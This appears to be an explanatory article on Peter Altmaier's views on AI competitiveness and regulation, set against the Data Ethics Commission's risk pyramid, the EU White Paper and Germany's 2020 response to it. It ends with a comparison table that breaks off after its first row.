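# Peter Altmaier on AI competitiveness and regulation in German and EU policy

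## Altmaier's case for competitiveness

Peter Altmaier is a German politician from Angela Merkel's party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). He was federal minister for economic affairs and energy from March 2018 to December 2021, while the European Union moved from a strategy on artificial intelligence (AI) to a draft law. He repeatedly complained that Germany did well in AI research but badly at turning research into products, and he wanted the state to help close that gap. His views on rules for AI are less clear, since most of the German texts on that subject came from his officials or from the federal government as a whole.

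Altmaier's ministry (BMWi) controlled industrial policy, ran a network of advice centres for smaller firms and funded university start-ups, but it shared control of AI policy with other ministries. The cabinet adopted the national AI strategy in November 2018 on a joint proposal from Altmaier, the research minister Anja Karliczek and the labour minister Hubertus Heil, whose Social Democrats were the CDU's coalition partner. Because three ministries proposed it, the strategy cannot be treated as Altmaier's personal view. BMWi listed three aims: to make Germany and Europe leaders in AI and so secure their competitiveness, to keep the technology responsible and useful to society, and to embed it ethically and legally through public dialogue and active policy.

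### Dates and terms

Five dates mark the path to the European law:

- 23 October 2019: the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the German government had appointed in 2018, delivered 75 recommendations on data and algorithms. The justice ministry, not Altmaier's, presented them, according to Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019).
- 19 February 2020: the European Commission's *Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), in English the White Paper, opened a consultation on a future AI law.
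- Mid-2020: the German federal government sent Brussels a joint statement on the White Paper, the government response.
- 21 April 2021: the European Commission proposed the AI Act.
- August 2024: the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force. Altmaier had been out of office for more than two and a half years.

The 2021 draft takes a risk-based approach. Mayer Brown's *The European Union Proposes New Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explained that the draft sorts uses of AI into three classes of risk (unacceptable, high and low) by the danger they pose to people's safety and basic rights, with tighter restrictions for greater danger. It imposes few or no duties for spam filters but many for software that ranks job applicants. Uses that can do serious harm, and therefore have to meet special requirements, are called high-risk AI. The maker of a high-risk system must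 complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements, before selling it. Depending on the product, the maker does this itself or pays an outside body to do it.

The cost of such checks particularly worries small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The EU usually defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most 50 million euros or a balance sheet of at most 43 million. In Germany they largely overlap with the Mittelstand, the mostly owner-run companies that German politicians treat as central to the economy.

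### His statements, 2018 to 2020

One of Altmaier's first statements on AI as minister was among his most favourable to regulation. On 26 April 2018 he met Andrus Ansip, the European Commission's vice-president for the digital single market, to discuss the Commission's new AI strategy and a package of rules for online platforms. BMWi (2018) quoted him welcoming both. The rules would require trading platforms such as Amazon and search engines such as Google to state the main criteria behind their rankings, and Altmaier expected this to help the SMEs that sell through them. On AI, he wanted a special initiative to move research into business, and added, "We also need to define basic ethical standards". He did not say who should define them or whether they should be binding.

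At the opening of the CEBIT technology fair in Hanover on 11 June 2018, Altmaier said that Germany was "already at the cutting edge of AI research" and now had to lead in applying it. He said German companies should build their own platforms in industry, mobility and health. BMWi's report of the speech, *Federal Minister Altmaier opens CEBIT 2018* (2018), also paraphrases him as saying that lawmakers owe business a framework that offers legal certainty and leaves room for new services and business models.

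That summer he wrote a guest article for the business daily Handelsblatt. Simon (2018), in *Politik für die Maschinen*, quotes him there as calling AI "keine Innovation wie viele andere" (not an innovation like many others) and predicting that within a few years it would pervade every area of the economy and of life. Altmaier cited a study for his ministry which estimated that AI would add about 32 billion euros of value in manufacturing over five years. That is a third of the growth expected in the sector, according to BMWK's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a page from the same ministry under its later name. Simon also reports that in early July Altmaier had suggested a European AI company modelled on Airbus to compete with Google and others, above all in self-driving cars.

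Others in Berlin were more explicit about regulation. The German Federal Government's *Eckpunkte der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), the cabinet's outline of 18 July for the AI strategy, promised to examine whether the legal framework needed developing to give a high degree of legal certainty. It also promised regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a technology in practice under supervision and the state learns which rules need adapting. In a July paper, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, CDU/CSU (2018), called for as much regulation as necessary and as little as possible, and for no new regulation of new business models. Altmaier sat in that group, but a month earlier he had asked for a legal framework, and the flat refusal of new rules is the group's wording, not his.

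When the cabinet adopted the AI strategy on 15 November 2018, Altmaier called AI "a key technology for the whole economy", including the crafts, trade, services and agriculture. He promised 3 billion euros over the coming years, AI instructors for SMEs, and a data infrastructure that could keep pace with the large platforms. He said nothing about rules in his statement. In the same BMWi press release, Karliczek invited the public to take part in the "ethical, legal and cultural shaping" of AI, and Heil wanted employees involved whenever their firms introduced it. The government presented the strategy in detail on 3 and 4 December in Nuremberg at its Digital Summit, an annual conference with business and researchers.

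The fullest account of Altmaier's economic thinking is BMWi's *National Industrial Strategy 2030* (2019), which he presented on 5 February 2019. Euronews' *Germany first* (2019) reported it as a plan to protect the country against China and the United States. In his signed foreword, Altmaier warns that losing key technological skills would have "dramatic consequences for our way of life". He accepts state intervention only where companies' separate decisions fail to keep an economy innovative and competitive.

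In the main text, the ministry described AI as probably the greatest breakthrough since the steam engine. It estimated that Germany and Europe would lose more than half of the value added in self-driving cars if the digital platform came from the United States and the battery from Asia. It therefore considered direct state involvement in AI justified, under the label "AI-Airbus".

Two passages in that text could be misread as positions on AI regulation. In one, the ministry announces a "principle of proportionality", by which it means that the state may intervene more in the economy the more an activity matters economically. For AI, that was an argument for more state involvement. In the other, the ministry complains that state intervention has raised the costs of German industry. Its examples are environmental protection, climate policy, the energy transition and social policy, and it wants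 to tackle energy prices, company taxes and social security contributions. eco (2019), an association of internet companies, dates the final version of the strategy to 29 November 2019.

BMWi's *Teilnahme BM Altmaier an der Sendung Maybrit Illner* (2019), a set of notes Altmaier's officials prepared for his talk show appearance on 7 March 2019, gives a glimpse of their priorities. The AI page is mostly about getting research into companies. Instructors from 25 regional centres were to visit at least 1,000 firms a year. The notes also included a line that Germany welcomed the EU's draft ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, but the officials marked it "reactive", for use only if the subject came up. The notes do not show whether Altmaier used any of these lines on air.

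Altmaier had an obvious opportunity to respond to the Data Ethics Commission's proposals at the Digital Summit in Dortmund at the end of October 2019, days after the commission had reported. His statement of 28 October, in BMWi's *Altmaier* (2019), instead argued that data were becoming "the most important raw material of the future", that Europe needed its own data infrastructure, and that Germany should produce internationally successful platforms. It was Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, not Altmaier, who warned against misplaced regulatory zeal at the summit, according to Bitkom's *German Digital Summit paves the way for the platform economy*.

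At the Digital Summit on 30 November 2020, the German Institute for Standardization (DIN) and its partners presented a roadmap for technical standards in AI, to which about 300 experts had contributed, according to DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence*. Altmaier said at the summit that standards ensure "trust in AI systems" and pave the way for AI from Germany, according to DIN's *AI made in Germany*.

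Two days later the cabinet adopted an update of the AI strategy. The coalition had already decided in June to raise planned spending from 3 to 5 billion euros by 2025. In the update the German Federal Government (2020) conceded that only around six per cent of the companies in a recent survey used AI, a low figure after two years of a strategy built around transfer. Bitkom (2020) complained that the update lacked clear priorities and targets for measuring success later.

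A search of ministry press releases and news coverage found no direct quotation from Altmaier on the White Paper, overregulation of AI or the draft AI Act of April 2021. The search did not cover his Bundestag speeches or the ministry's German press archive, so one may exist. The closest text is the German Federal Government's response to the White Paper, *Stellungnahme der Bundesregierung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, which calls for a framework that avoids overregulation. Several ministries wrote it together, so the wording cannot be attributed to Altmaier alone. The Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the CDU, attacked the White Paper in *Rahmenbedingungen für Künstliche Intelligenz in der EU* for dwelling on risks and losing sight of opportunities, but it was not speaking for the minister.

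### The argument from small firms

Together, these statements suggest a case for light and uniform AI rules, though Altmaier never set it out in one place. The case has four steps, some better supported than others.

1. AI will decide which countries keep a strong industry. This is in Altmaier's own words, in the Handelsblatt article and in his statement of November 2018.
2. German industry rests on SMEs. The ministry wrote in the industrial strategy that in industrial SMEs lies "the special strength of our country". Altmaier himself promised these firms help and spoke of what they stood to gain from platform rules.
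3. The fixed costs of complying with a law weigh most on small firms. This is a reconstruction. The nearest thing to it is the ministry's complaint in the industrial strategy about state-made costs, which concerned environmental, climate, energy and social policy and did not mention AI rules or single out small firms.
4. AI rules should therefore be proportionate to the risk and the same across the EU. This is largely a reconstruction too. Altmaier asked for a legal framework that leaves room for innovation, and he backed the digital single market. The explicit demand for EU-wide AI rules is in the government response.

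The case depends mainly on the cost step, which can be illustrated with invented figures. If complying with a law costs every company 20,000 euros, a firm with a turnover of 2 million euros spends 1 per cent of its turnover on compliance, while a group with a turnover of 2 billion spends 0.001 per cent. If both keep 5 per cent of turnover as profit before this expense, the small firm loses a fifth of its annual profit and the large group 0.02 per cent.

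The demand for uniform rules follows from the same calculation. If the small firm sells in five EU countries and each country's AI law requires a separate 20,000-euro procedure, it pays 100,000 euros, which is 5 per cent of its turnover and its entire profit for the year. It might reasonably decide to sell only in its home market. A single European procedure would bring the cost back to 20,000 euros, so a minister worried about small exporters has a reason to prefer one EU law to separate national laws, even if he would rather have fewer rules overall.

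The strength of this argument depends on which costs are fixed. Reading the law and setting up a compliance process cost much the same in a firm of twenty people as in one of twenty thousand. But assessment costs rise with the number of products, so a group with two hundred AI products pays for many more assessments than a workshop with one. A small manufacturer that buys an AI tool also leaves most of the paperwork to the seller, and a risk-based law requires little of a firm whose systems are low-risk.

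A small company can build a dangerous system, and faulty software does the same harm to an applicant it rejects whatever the size of its developer. The cost argument is a good reason to offer small firms cheap procedures, advice and regulatory sandboxes, but a much weaker one for exempting them from the rules altogether, which Altmaier does not ask for in his statements.

### Trust and legal certainty

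The counterargument is that regulation is part of competitiveness. A small engineering company can rarely test for itself whether an AI product is safe, so it may well put off buying. A developer that does not know which rules will apply in three years, or who will pay when something goes wrong, may put off investing. Clear rules address both problems. The government made this case in the 2020 update, where it expected legal certainty to reduce users' reservations and give companies "investment security". Six per cent of the surveyed firms used AI, and no AI law had yet imposed compliance costs, so hesitant buyers were at least as plausible an obstacle to German AI as those costs.

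Altmaier accepted much of this. At CEBIT he said lawmakers had to provide legal certainty as well as room for new business models, and in November 2020 he said standards create trust. Ulrich Nussbaum, a state secretary in his ministry, had asked for reliable norms and standards a year earlier in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019). DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, said on the same occasion that a reliable framework would open the world market to German companies, especially the smaller firms of the Mittelstand.

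But technical standards are normally voluntary, and a company can ignore them if it is willing to lose customers. A minister can therefore welcome standards without committing to conformity assessments or bans. The binding duties that Altmaier specifically welcomed, in April 2018, applied to platforms such as Amazon and Google and stood to benefit the small firms he worried about.

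## The Data Ethics Commission's case for binding rules

The Data Ethics Commission proposed an EU regulation that would impose binding duties on algorithmic systems in every sector, well beyond the online platforms whose regulation Altmaier had welcomed in 2018. It would set stricter duties for systems that can do more harm and ban the worst uses.

### Mandate and members

The idea for the Data Ethics Commission came from the early 2018 coalition agreement between the CDU, its sister party CSU and the Social Democrats. The three parties argued that settling ethical questions about data could speed up digital development, as commission member Marit Hansen recalled in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020). The government appointed the commission on 18 July 2018, the same day as the cabinet's outline for the AI strategy. The interior and justice ministries, not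 Altmaier's, took the lead in selecting members and put the government's questions to them.

The commission had until autumn 2019 to draw up ethical guidelines for protecting the individual, preserving social cohesion and promoting prosperity, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission*. Its task therefore included the economy from the start. The questions it had to address covered algorithmic predictions and decisions, AI, and data.

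Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law, and Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics, chaired the sixteen-member commission. The other members included the heads of the national consumer federation and the Federation of German Industries (BDI), and an adviser from the European Commission's justice department. Another member, Wolfgang Wahlster, ran the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and led the steering group for DIN's roadmap on AI standards. Hansen, the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, wrote that there were more lawyers than members from any other discipline and that only a few members had solid training in ethics.

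All members, including the BDI, adopted the recommendations by consensus, according to FIfF-Kommunikation. That makes the report hard to dismiss as the work of data protection officials alone, though a media law professor quoted by Science Media Center found their perspective perhaps a little too visible in the recommendations on data.

### Why ethics and existing law fell short

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) argued in an official summary of its 240-page report that ethical principles cannot make legislation unnecessary, especially where fundamental rights are at stake and an elected legislature has to decide. For example, a company that writes its own ethics code for recruitment software decides for itself how much protection from discrimination job applicants get. The commission added that legal rules give citizens and companies a basis for trust in the digital transformation.

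The Data Ethics Commission wrote that not everything that matters ethically can or should become law, and that overly rigid and detailed laws could create so much bureaucracy that German innovation falls behind developments abroad. It therefore wanted technical standards and self-regulation alongside legislation. The warning about rigid laws is close to Altmaier's own request for a framework that leaves room for new business models.

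Germany already had plenty of relevant law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The commission found several gaps in it:

- Data protection law covers personal data, but a system can injure people or damage property without processing any.
- Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine takes entirely by itself. The commission also wanted safeguards where a human formally decides but the software's output leaves little real choice, and where a human merely draws on a calculated result. In practice, it argued, such systems can affect people almost as strongly.
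- Anti-discrimination law protects people on the basis of listed characteristics. An algorithm can disadvantage a group that shares some other feature, such as a postcode.
- Complex and partly autonomous systems strain the rules on liability. The commission wanted a bank that checks creditworthiness with an autonomous system to be at least as liable to its customer as if an employee had done the check.

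The commission acknowledged that existing law already offered many instruments against abusive uses of data, but complained that authorities used them too little, especially against powerful companies. It asked for more staff for these authorities. That would improve enforcement but could not close a gap in the law's coverage, so the argument for new rules does not depend on how well the old ones worked.

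The commission proposed to close these gaps with an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, abbreviated in German as EUVAS. The regulation would set general rules on which systems are permissible, how operators must design and explain them, what rights affected people have and who supervises compliance. EU and national laws for particular sectors would add the detail. The regulation would also cover systems that don't use AI, because the commission regarded AI as only one kind of algorithmic system, and a simple scoring formula can discriminate just as a neural network can.

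One reason to act at European level was that the GDPR is itself EU law, and the commission wanted to rethink the division of labour between it and the new regulation. The commission also warned that a country too dependent on others turns from a "rule maker" into a "rule taker". Kelber (2019), the federal data protection commissioner, had also sat on the commission. In his talk *Alle meine Daten*, he made the more commercial argument that clear European rules would give developers legal certainty and a level playing field, provided the rules applied to every company selling in the EU, wherever it was based.

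### How to judge potential for harm

The duties in this scheme depend on a system's potential for harm, which the commission defined as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

The severity of potential harm depends on what is at stake (such as privacy, life and health, or equal treatment), how badly an individual could suffer and how many people the system affects. Harm to society counts separately, since it can exceed the sum of individual losses. The likelihood of harm depends on the algorithm's role in a decision, the complexity of the decision, its effects and whether anyone can reverse them. Both severity and likelihood can also depend on the operator. A public authority or a company with great market power may do more harm with the same software than a small firm.

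Hansen's example of a spam filter shows why the commission looked at the whole system of software, people and procedures instead of the code alone. Few users understand how the filter sorts their mail, but its potential for harm is low if it moves suspicious messages to a folder they check regularly, because they can recover anything it misplaces. A filter that used the same sorting algorithm but deleted those messages permanently would be riskier.

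The summary contains no formula for combining severity and likelihood. The commission left the legislature to draw up a test with fixed criteria, and that omission drew criticism. An information systems researcher from Münster, quoted by Science Media Center, asked who would set the levels and whether the process would have democratic legitimacy. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that broadly supported tighter rules, expected several of the thousands of existing systems to fall between categories (Meyer, 2019, *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold*).

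### The five criticality levels

The commission arranged its criticality levels as a pyramid, with the least harmful systems at the bottom and duties accumulating toward the top. Kelber reported the commission's example for each level.

- Level 1 is for systems with little or no potential for harm. They need no special supervision and have to meet only the general quality requirements that apply to products without algorithms. The example is the algorithm in a drinks vending machine.
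- Level 2 is for systems with some potential for harm, such as software that changes prices with demand but charges every customer the same. Operators would have to disclose that they use such a system and publish an assessment of its risks, including error rates and possible bias. Authorities could demand information and carry out checks afterwards, for instance when they had good reason to suspect a malfunction.
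- Level 3 is for regular or clear potential for harm, as with prices tailored to the individual customer. Here authorities could also require approval before the system goes into use. Kelber said this should apply to specific cases.
- Level 4 is for considerable potential for harm. The example is credit scoring by companies with massive market power. Operators might have to publish the factors in the calculation, their weights, the underlying data and the decision model. An authority could monitor the system continuously through a live interface.
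- Level 5 is for an unacceptable potential for harm and leads to a full or partial ban. The example is an autonomous weapon that kills on an algorithm's decision. Kelber distinguished this from software that merely helps a human recognise objects.

The Datenethikkommission proposed two rules for every level, including level 1. Operators would have to label a machine wherever people could mistake it for a human in an ethically relevant way. State use of algorithms, which the commission considered especially sensitive in general, would require at least a comprehensive risk assessment.

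For business, the most important boundary is between levels 1 and 2, where specific regulation begins. The vending machine is easy to classify, but the pricing example covers a lot of ordinary commerce. A small hotel whose software raises room prices on busy weekends would seem to belong at level 2 and would have to publish a risk assessment. The summary does not exempt small companies, although an authority judging a small hotel's potential for harm might count its lack of market power in its favour.

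### The objections from industry

On the day the commission delivered its report, the digital association Bitkom (2019) warned of a "Regulierungswut", a rage to regulate. Its president, Achim Berg, said the aim could not be to turn Germany back into an "analogue island state". Bitkom accused the commission of placing almost all algorithms under general suspicion instead of picking out a narrow group of dangerous ones. Berg pointed to route planning, weather forecasts and music recommendations, very few of which threaten anyone's life or equal treatment. Bitkom considered a risk assessment for every algorithm unnecessary and, given their number, impossible. It argued that existing contract, consumer, anti-discrimination, liability and data protection law should be enough in most cases.

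The internet industry association eco (2019) criticised the proposed EU regulation. Its board member Oliver Süme said that a general regulation on algorithms could seriously slow digitalisation, because all digitalisation is based on algorithms. eco also doubted that ethical standards required new rules and labels for services such as chatbots. It preferred continued debate and voluntary commitments by companies, and cited its own complaints office for illegal internet content as a success.

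Kelber replied to the charge of general suspicion in his November talk, saying that the vast majority of algorithms obviously belong at level 1 and create no specific duties for their developers. He gave no count, and the official summary contains no estimate of how many systems fall into each level. Wendehorst (2024), in *Datenethikkommission revisited*, later described the pyramid as having a large "green zone", also without giving a count.

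The commission's answer nevertheless deals with much of Bitkom's complaint. Weather forecasts and most music recommendations would probably fall under level 1, and the commission wanted published risk assessments only from level 2 upwards. Level 1 expressly includes systems with no potential for harm, and the commission gave the algorithm in a vending machine as its example of something that needs no special rules. Yet in a position paper the following April, Bitkom (2020) objected that the commission had attributed a potential for harm even to that algorithm.

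Bitkom's objection to the work of classification was stronger. A company must determine its system's level before it can know that it has no duties, and Wendehorst's slides describe that classification as open to review. Classifying a vending machine takes minutes, but pricing software near the boundary could require a lawyer, and the answer might change when the company adds a feature. Bitkom also feared that broad regulation could work against the government's own AI strategy. In a separate passage calling for restraint on further data rules, it cited a survey in which 95 per cent of companies thought the GDPR's existing requirements could not be implemented in full. That figure concerns data protection, not the proposed regulation, but it may help explain why companies were wary of another general EU law.

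### The government's reply

Members of parliament from the right-wing AfD asked the federal government what it was doing to make algorithmic decisions open to scrutiny. In its reply of 5 November 2019, the government promised to evaluate the commission's recommendations and examine which measures, if any, were necessary at national and European level, but it did not commit itself to any. It acknowledged that algorithms can entrench social inequality when their training data already contain discrimination. The justice ministry sent the reply on behalf of the whole government, so it is not evidence of Altmaier's own views.

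In her 2024 review, Wendehorst found that lawmakers had later taken up the overwhelming majority of the recommendations in some form, almost entirely through EU legislation. She also said that the EU had drawn on the commission's pyramid and risk-based approach. As a former co-chair of the commission, she had an interest in finding that its work had been influential.

### The commission and Altmaier compared

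A web search found no reaction by Altmaier to the commission's report. The comparison must therefore rely on his statements about related subjects.

The commission wanted binding rules even for systems well below high risk, since its level 2 duties apply to those with only some potential for harm. Altmaier never said where he would draw the line. His concern for smaller firms would be a reason to exempt that hotel's pricing software from paperwork. But the platform rules he welcomed in April 2018 would require transparency and not prior approval, much like the lighter duties at level 2. So he did not object in principle to binding rules for software that is not especially dangerous, at least when the rules helped small sellers against large platforms.

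The commission explicitly called for one EU regulation that would set common principles for all sectors and leave details and supervision largely to each sector. Altmaier backed the European digital single market and asked for legal certainty, positions that are consistent with a single law but do not require one. A company that sells the same software to hospitals and factories would benefit from shared definitions, but it would gain less if the law were too general for the company to know what to do. According to Science Media Center, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research saw that danger in the proposed regulation.

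Altmaier and the commission were closest on trust. Kelber called trust the currency of digitalisation and accused some business associations of forgetting it. Hansen told Meyer that regulation helps companies because they then know "what guarantees to demand from their suppliers". In 2020 Altmaier also said that AI needs trust, but he was speaking about voluntary technical standards. The commission also asked the government to promote standards, but it placed them between state regulation and pure self-regulation. For systems that can do serious harm, it wanted an authority with the power to refuse approval.

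## The German government's answer to the 2020 White Paper

The European Commission's White Paper, *Weissbuch Zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), came out four months after the Data Ethics Commission's report and was less ambitious. It covered only AI, not algorithmic systems in general, and proposed new binding duties only for high-risk AI. The German government welcomed the plan in principle and asked for relief for research and small firms, but it also wanted rules for some systems that the plan would have exempted.

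### The two-part test

The European Commission wanted everyone concerned to be able to tell easily whether an AI use is high-risk. It proposed a two-part test, and a use would normally have to meet both conditions:

1. The sector is one whose typical activities make significant risks likely. The law would list these sectors in full, and the EU would review the list regularly. The examples were health care, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts.
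2. The particular use within that sector is also likely to create significant risks. A fault in a hospital's appointment system would normally fail this condition, even though health care is on the list.

The EU could judge the second condition by how a use affects people, for example whether it might change their legal rights, threaten injury, death or considerable damage, or have effects they cannot reasonably avoid.

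The test keeps the law narrow and is quick for many companies, since a firm outside the listed sectors need not examine its product further. But it misses dangerous uses in unlisted sectors. Software that decides on loans can seriously harm a borrower, but banking was not among the sectors given as examples.

The European Commission therefore added exceptions. AI used in recruitment, or in situations that affect workers' rights, would count as high-risk in every sector. So would intrusive surveillance technology, including remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance in public places by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission might later add certain uses that affect consumer rights.

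High-risk systems would face six kinds of requirement:

- **Training data:** The data must be broad enough for safe use and representative enough to prevent illegal discrimination.
- **Records:** Companies must document their data and training methods and, in certain justified cases, keep the data themselves.
- **Information:** Companies must state what a system can do, where its limits lie and how accurate it should be. People must learn that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.
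- **Robustness and accuracy:** Systems must give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand manipulation.
- **Human oversight:** The form depends on the use. Only a human might reject a claim for social benefits, for example, while software might reject a credit card application if a human can review the decision later.
- **Remote biometric identification:** Special requirements would apply, and the European Commission announced a public debate on what could justify such systems in public places.

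A conformity assessment before sale would check most of this, and systems that keep learning might need repeated assessments. Existing law would continue to apply to all other AI. Companies could also join a voluntary labelling scheme, whose rules would then bind them.

The European Commission also wanted to avoid an overly prescriptive law because such a law would burden small and medium-sized firms in particular.

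### Date and authorship

The government response is undated. Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs* (2020) reported on it on 1 July 2020, citing the news site Euractiv. Justicia's *Germany calls for tightened AI regulation at EU level* (2020), dated 2 July, places the response four months after the White Paper, which suggests it was issued in June.

It is unknown which ministries led the work on the response. It names no minister or lead ministry, and Global Government Forum attributes it only to the German government. The three ministries behind the AI strategy are obvious candidates because they had drawn up the strategy's 2018 outline together, as the law firm Noerr reported in *German federal government* (2018). But the response also deals at length with civil liability and with AI in the security agencies, which are matters for the justice and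 interior ministries.

### Where the government asked for lighter rules

The German Federal Government wanted any necessary rules to promote innovation instead of holding it back, and to apply across the EU to strengthen the single market. It welcomed in principle the European Commission's approach to a framework that, among other things, avoids overregulation, and did not accuse the White Paper of regulating too much.

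Its specific requests would have helped companies and researchers in several ways:

- **SMEs:** Requirements should not burden them disproportionately. Because conformity assessments cost time and money, the government supported advice and online tools for SMEs, and equal representation for them on standards committees.
- **Harmless uses:** Applications with no potential for harm should face no specific control.
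- **Research:** The EU should examine exemptions for research and development. Someone who only evaluates a system, for instance in a laboratory, might need a limited check or none.
- **Regulatory sandboxes:** The EU should ideally combine its planned test centres with sandboxes. These could also aim at deregulation, provided they preserved safety standards.
- **Approvals:** A company should be able to get all the approvals it needs from a single contact point. Where checks for a product already exist, the EU should build on them.
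- **Emergencies:** In a crisis such as a pandemic, the EU might allow a quick and perhaps temporary market launch if the risks seemed manageable.

The European Commission had considered requiring training data to cover every scenario relevant to avoiding danger. The government also objected to this, arguing that people can only plan for recognisable and realistic risks, and suggested limiting the requirement to those. The limit matters to small developers, who could never prove that their data covered every scenario.

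On liability, the government largely defended existing law. The European Commission was considering whether to harmonise national rules on who pays for damage, including liability without fault for operators of especially risky AI. The government saw no current need for this. It argued that the danger depends on the type of object, such as a car, not on whether AI operates it. A special rule for AI could leave conventional and self-driving cars under different liability rules for decades. The government accepted only a limited revision of the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, and wanted it to be clear that software counts as a product.

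This position fits poorly with the argument that small exporters need the same rules everywhere. The government answered that national liability rules already differ for conventional technologies, and that no serious obstacles to innovation had come to light as a result. That may be true of manufacturers with long experience of foreign courts, but a young software company selling abroad for the first time would still have to learn each country's rules on operator liability.

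### Where it asked for more than Brussels

The German government objected mainly to the White Paper's division of AI into high-risk uses and everything else. Because the European Commission had acknowledged that existing law does not cover certain aspects of AI, the government doubted that existing law would be enough for every system below high risk. It asked the Commission to work with the member states on a scheme with more than two classes, graded by the severity and likelihood of harm. The harms it listed included damage to life, health, property, democratic processes and the climate.

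This closely resembles the Data Ethics Commission's criticality levels, but the government did not name that commission. It wrote only that the EU could draw on proposals from "further experts" when designing the governance of AI. It also did not fix the number of classes or say what duties would apply to the middle ones. The European Commission already knew the German model, since it had described the five levels in the White Paper.

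The government also used the White Paper's exceptions as an argument against the two-part test. It argued that if the law needs a special rule to cover recruitment software, the test must be missing some dangerous uses. It asked the Commission to reconsider whether a use should have to meet both conditions, and to widen the definition of high risk if necessary. Lending software might then count as high-risk despite its sector. The government also wanted AI defined broadly enough to cover as many applications as possible.

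For high-risk systems it asked for several additions:

- **Register and incident reports:** The EU should create a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and other incidents. Security agencies, which according to the government use almost exclusively high-risk AI, would deal with a central body of their own.
- **IT security:** A high standard should be mandatory. AI often classifies data by features that a human would not use, so people can find it hard to notice an attack that exploits them.
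- **Bans:** The EU should examine whether to prohibit certain applications. The government did not demand any particular ban, and said that the debate about allowing remote biometric identification at all was still under way.
- **Access for authorities:** Officials should be able to inspect algorithms and training data in other justified cases, not only after an accident.
- **Conformity assessment:** The government supported making it compulsory. Brussels thought that an advance check would generally not suit the duty to provide information, whereas the government saw no reason to exclude any requirement from the outset.

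These requests differ in firmness. The government called mandatory IT security indispensable, merely suggested the register and the reporting duty, and wanted bans examined.

### The reception

Both headlines from early July used the word "tighten" or "tightened". Global Government Forum reported that Germany wanted to tighten both the high-risk classification and the requirements. The article describes the stricter half of the response fairly but omits the requests on behalf of SMEs and research. Two of its examples are requests for clarity. The government wanted to know when and for how long companies would have to store data sets, and when human oversight would be compulsory. The answers could reduce a company's duties as easily as increase them.

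The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the German position more sharply. In *Germany Wants EU to Double Down on Idea That Would Hinder the AI Economy*, Chivot (2020) wrote that Germany had called on the EU to abandon its proposal and apply tougher rules in all sectors, even to AI without significant risk. She predicted that this would raise compliance costs and slow product launches, especially for SMEs. She said it made no sense, for example, to scrutinise dating apps as closely as credit scoring tools.

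The government welcomed the White Paper's approach in principle but wanted to change how the law would sort AI systems. It did not suggest the same scrutiny for a dating app as for a credit score, since a graded scheme is meant to treat them differently. Chivot also feared that companies would have to withdraw products already on sale until they had completed a risk assessment. The government supported a conformity assessment before a high-risk product enters the market, and again when a product already on sale changes substantially, but it did not call for a general withdrawal.

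She was still right about the direction of the change. A wider definition of high risk would require more products to go through conformity assessment, which the government itself described as costly and slow. A ten-person firm that sells lending software might avoid the assessment under the two-part test but need one under the German proposal. Support services would reduce the firm's costs but not eliminate them.

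The effect of the extra classes is harder to predict. A middle class could impose light duties on systems that would otherwise face none, or it could reduce the duties on some systems that a two-class law would treat as high-risk. The government probably expected more duties overall, since it justified the classes by doubting existing law. But it never specified those duties, so Chivot could not know how much they would cost an SME. She opposed even the White Paper's own conformity assessments as unnecessary, so she was comparing the German proposal with a much lighter system than the Commission's.

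### The business association, the coalition and the ministry

The CDU-linked Wirtschaftsrat went much further than the government in resisting new rules. It rejected the planned framework, arguing that the law should not single out one technology. It claimed that 80 to 90 per cent of industrial AI applications need no new regulation because existing laws, including those on data protection and machinery, already cover them. It gave no source or calculation for that figure. Even if the figure is right, it is a weak objection to a law confined to high-risk AI, because many of those applications would not be high-risk. The association wanted businesses to settle by contract who bears which risks in their dealings with each other. Like the government, it opposed a patchwork of national rules.

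On 8 September 2020 the coalition's parliamentary groups, CDU/CSU and SPD, introduced motion 19/22181, published as the Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020). The association eco (2020) expected parliament to pass it that week and urged members not to impose blanket regulation in advance.

The motion is friendlier to business in its emphasis than the government response. The groups wanted the EU to add an "ecosystem of agility", with room for experiments, to its plans for research and trust. They argued that AI should, in principle, face no higher regulatory hurdles than other technologies. They warned that overly detailed certification could lead to overregulation and slow innovation. They preferred to certify a company's processes because AI products are difficult to certify.

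But they also asked whether two risk classes were enough, and wanted the answer to take account of the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations. They were stricter than the government on liability, and wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable for any damage the AI causes, regardless of fault, much as vehicle owners are under German law.

In May 2020 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's federal states, passed a resolution on algorithms and digital sovereignty. The Bundesrat wanted European rules to apply to everyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based. Altmaier's economics ministry replied on behalf of the whole federal government in a letter of 9 March 2021, signed by Elisabeth Winkelmeier-Becker, a parliamentary state secretary (Bundesregierung, 2021). The letter repeats the 2020 passages on avoiding overregulation and sparing SMEs almost word for word,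 and still calls for concrete requirements, transparency and, where necessary, oversight. It omits most of the stricter requests of 2020.

| Issue | German Federal Government, 2020 | Wirtschaftsrat | Bundestag motion | Bundesregierung, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework for AI | Approval in principle | Rejection | Support, with room for innovation | Approval in principle |
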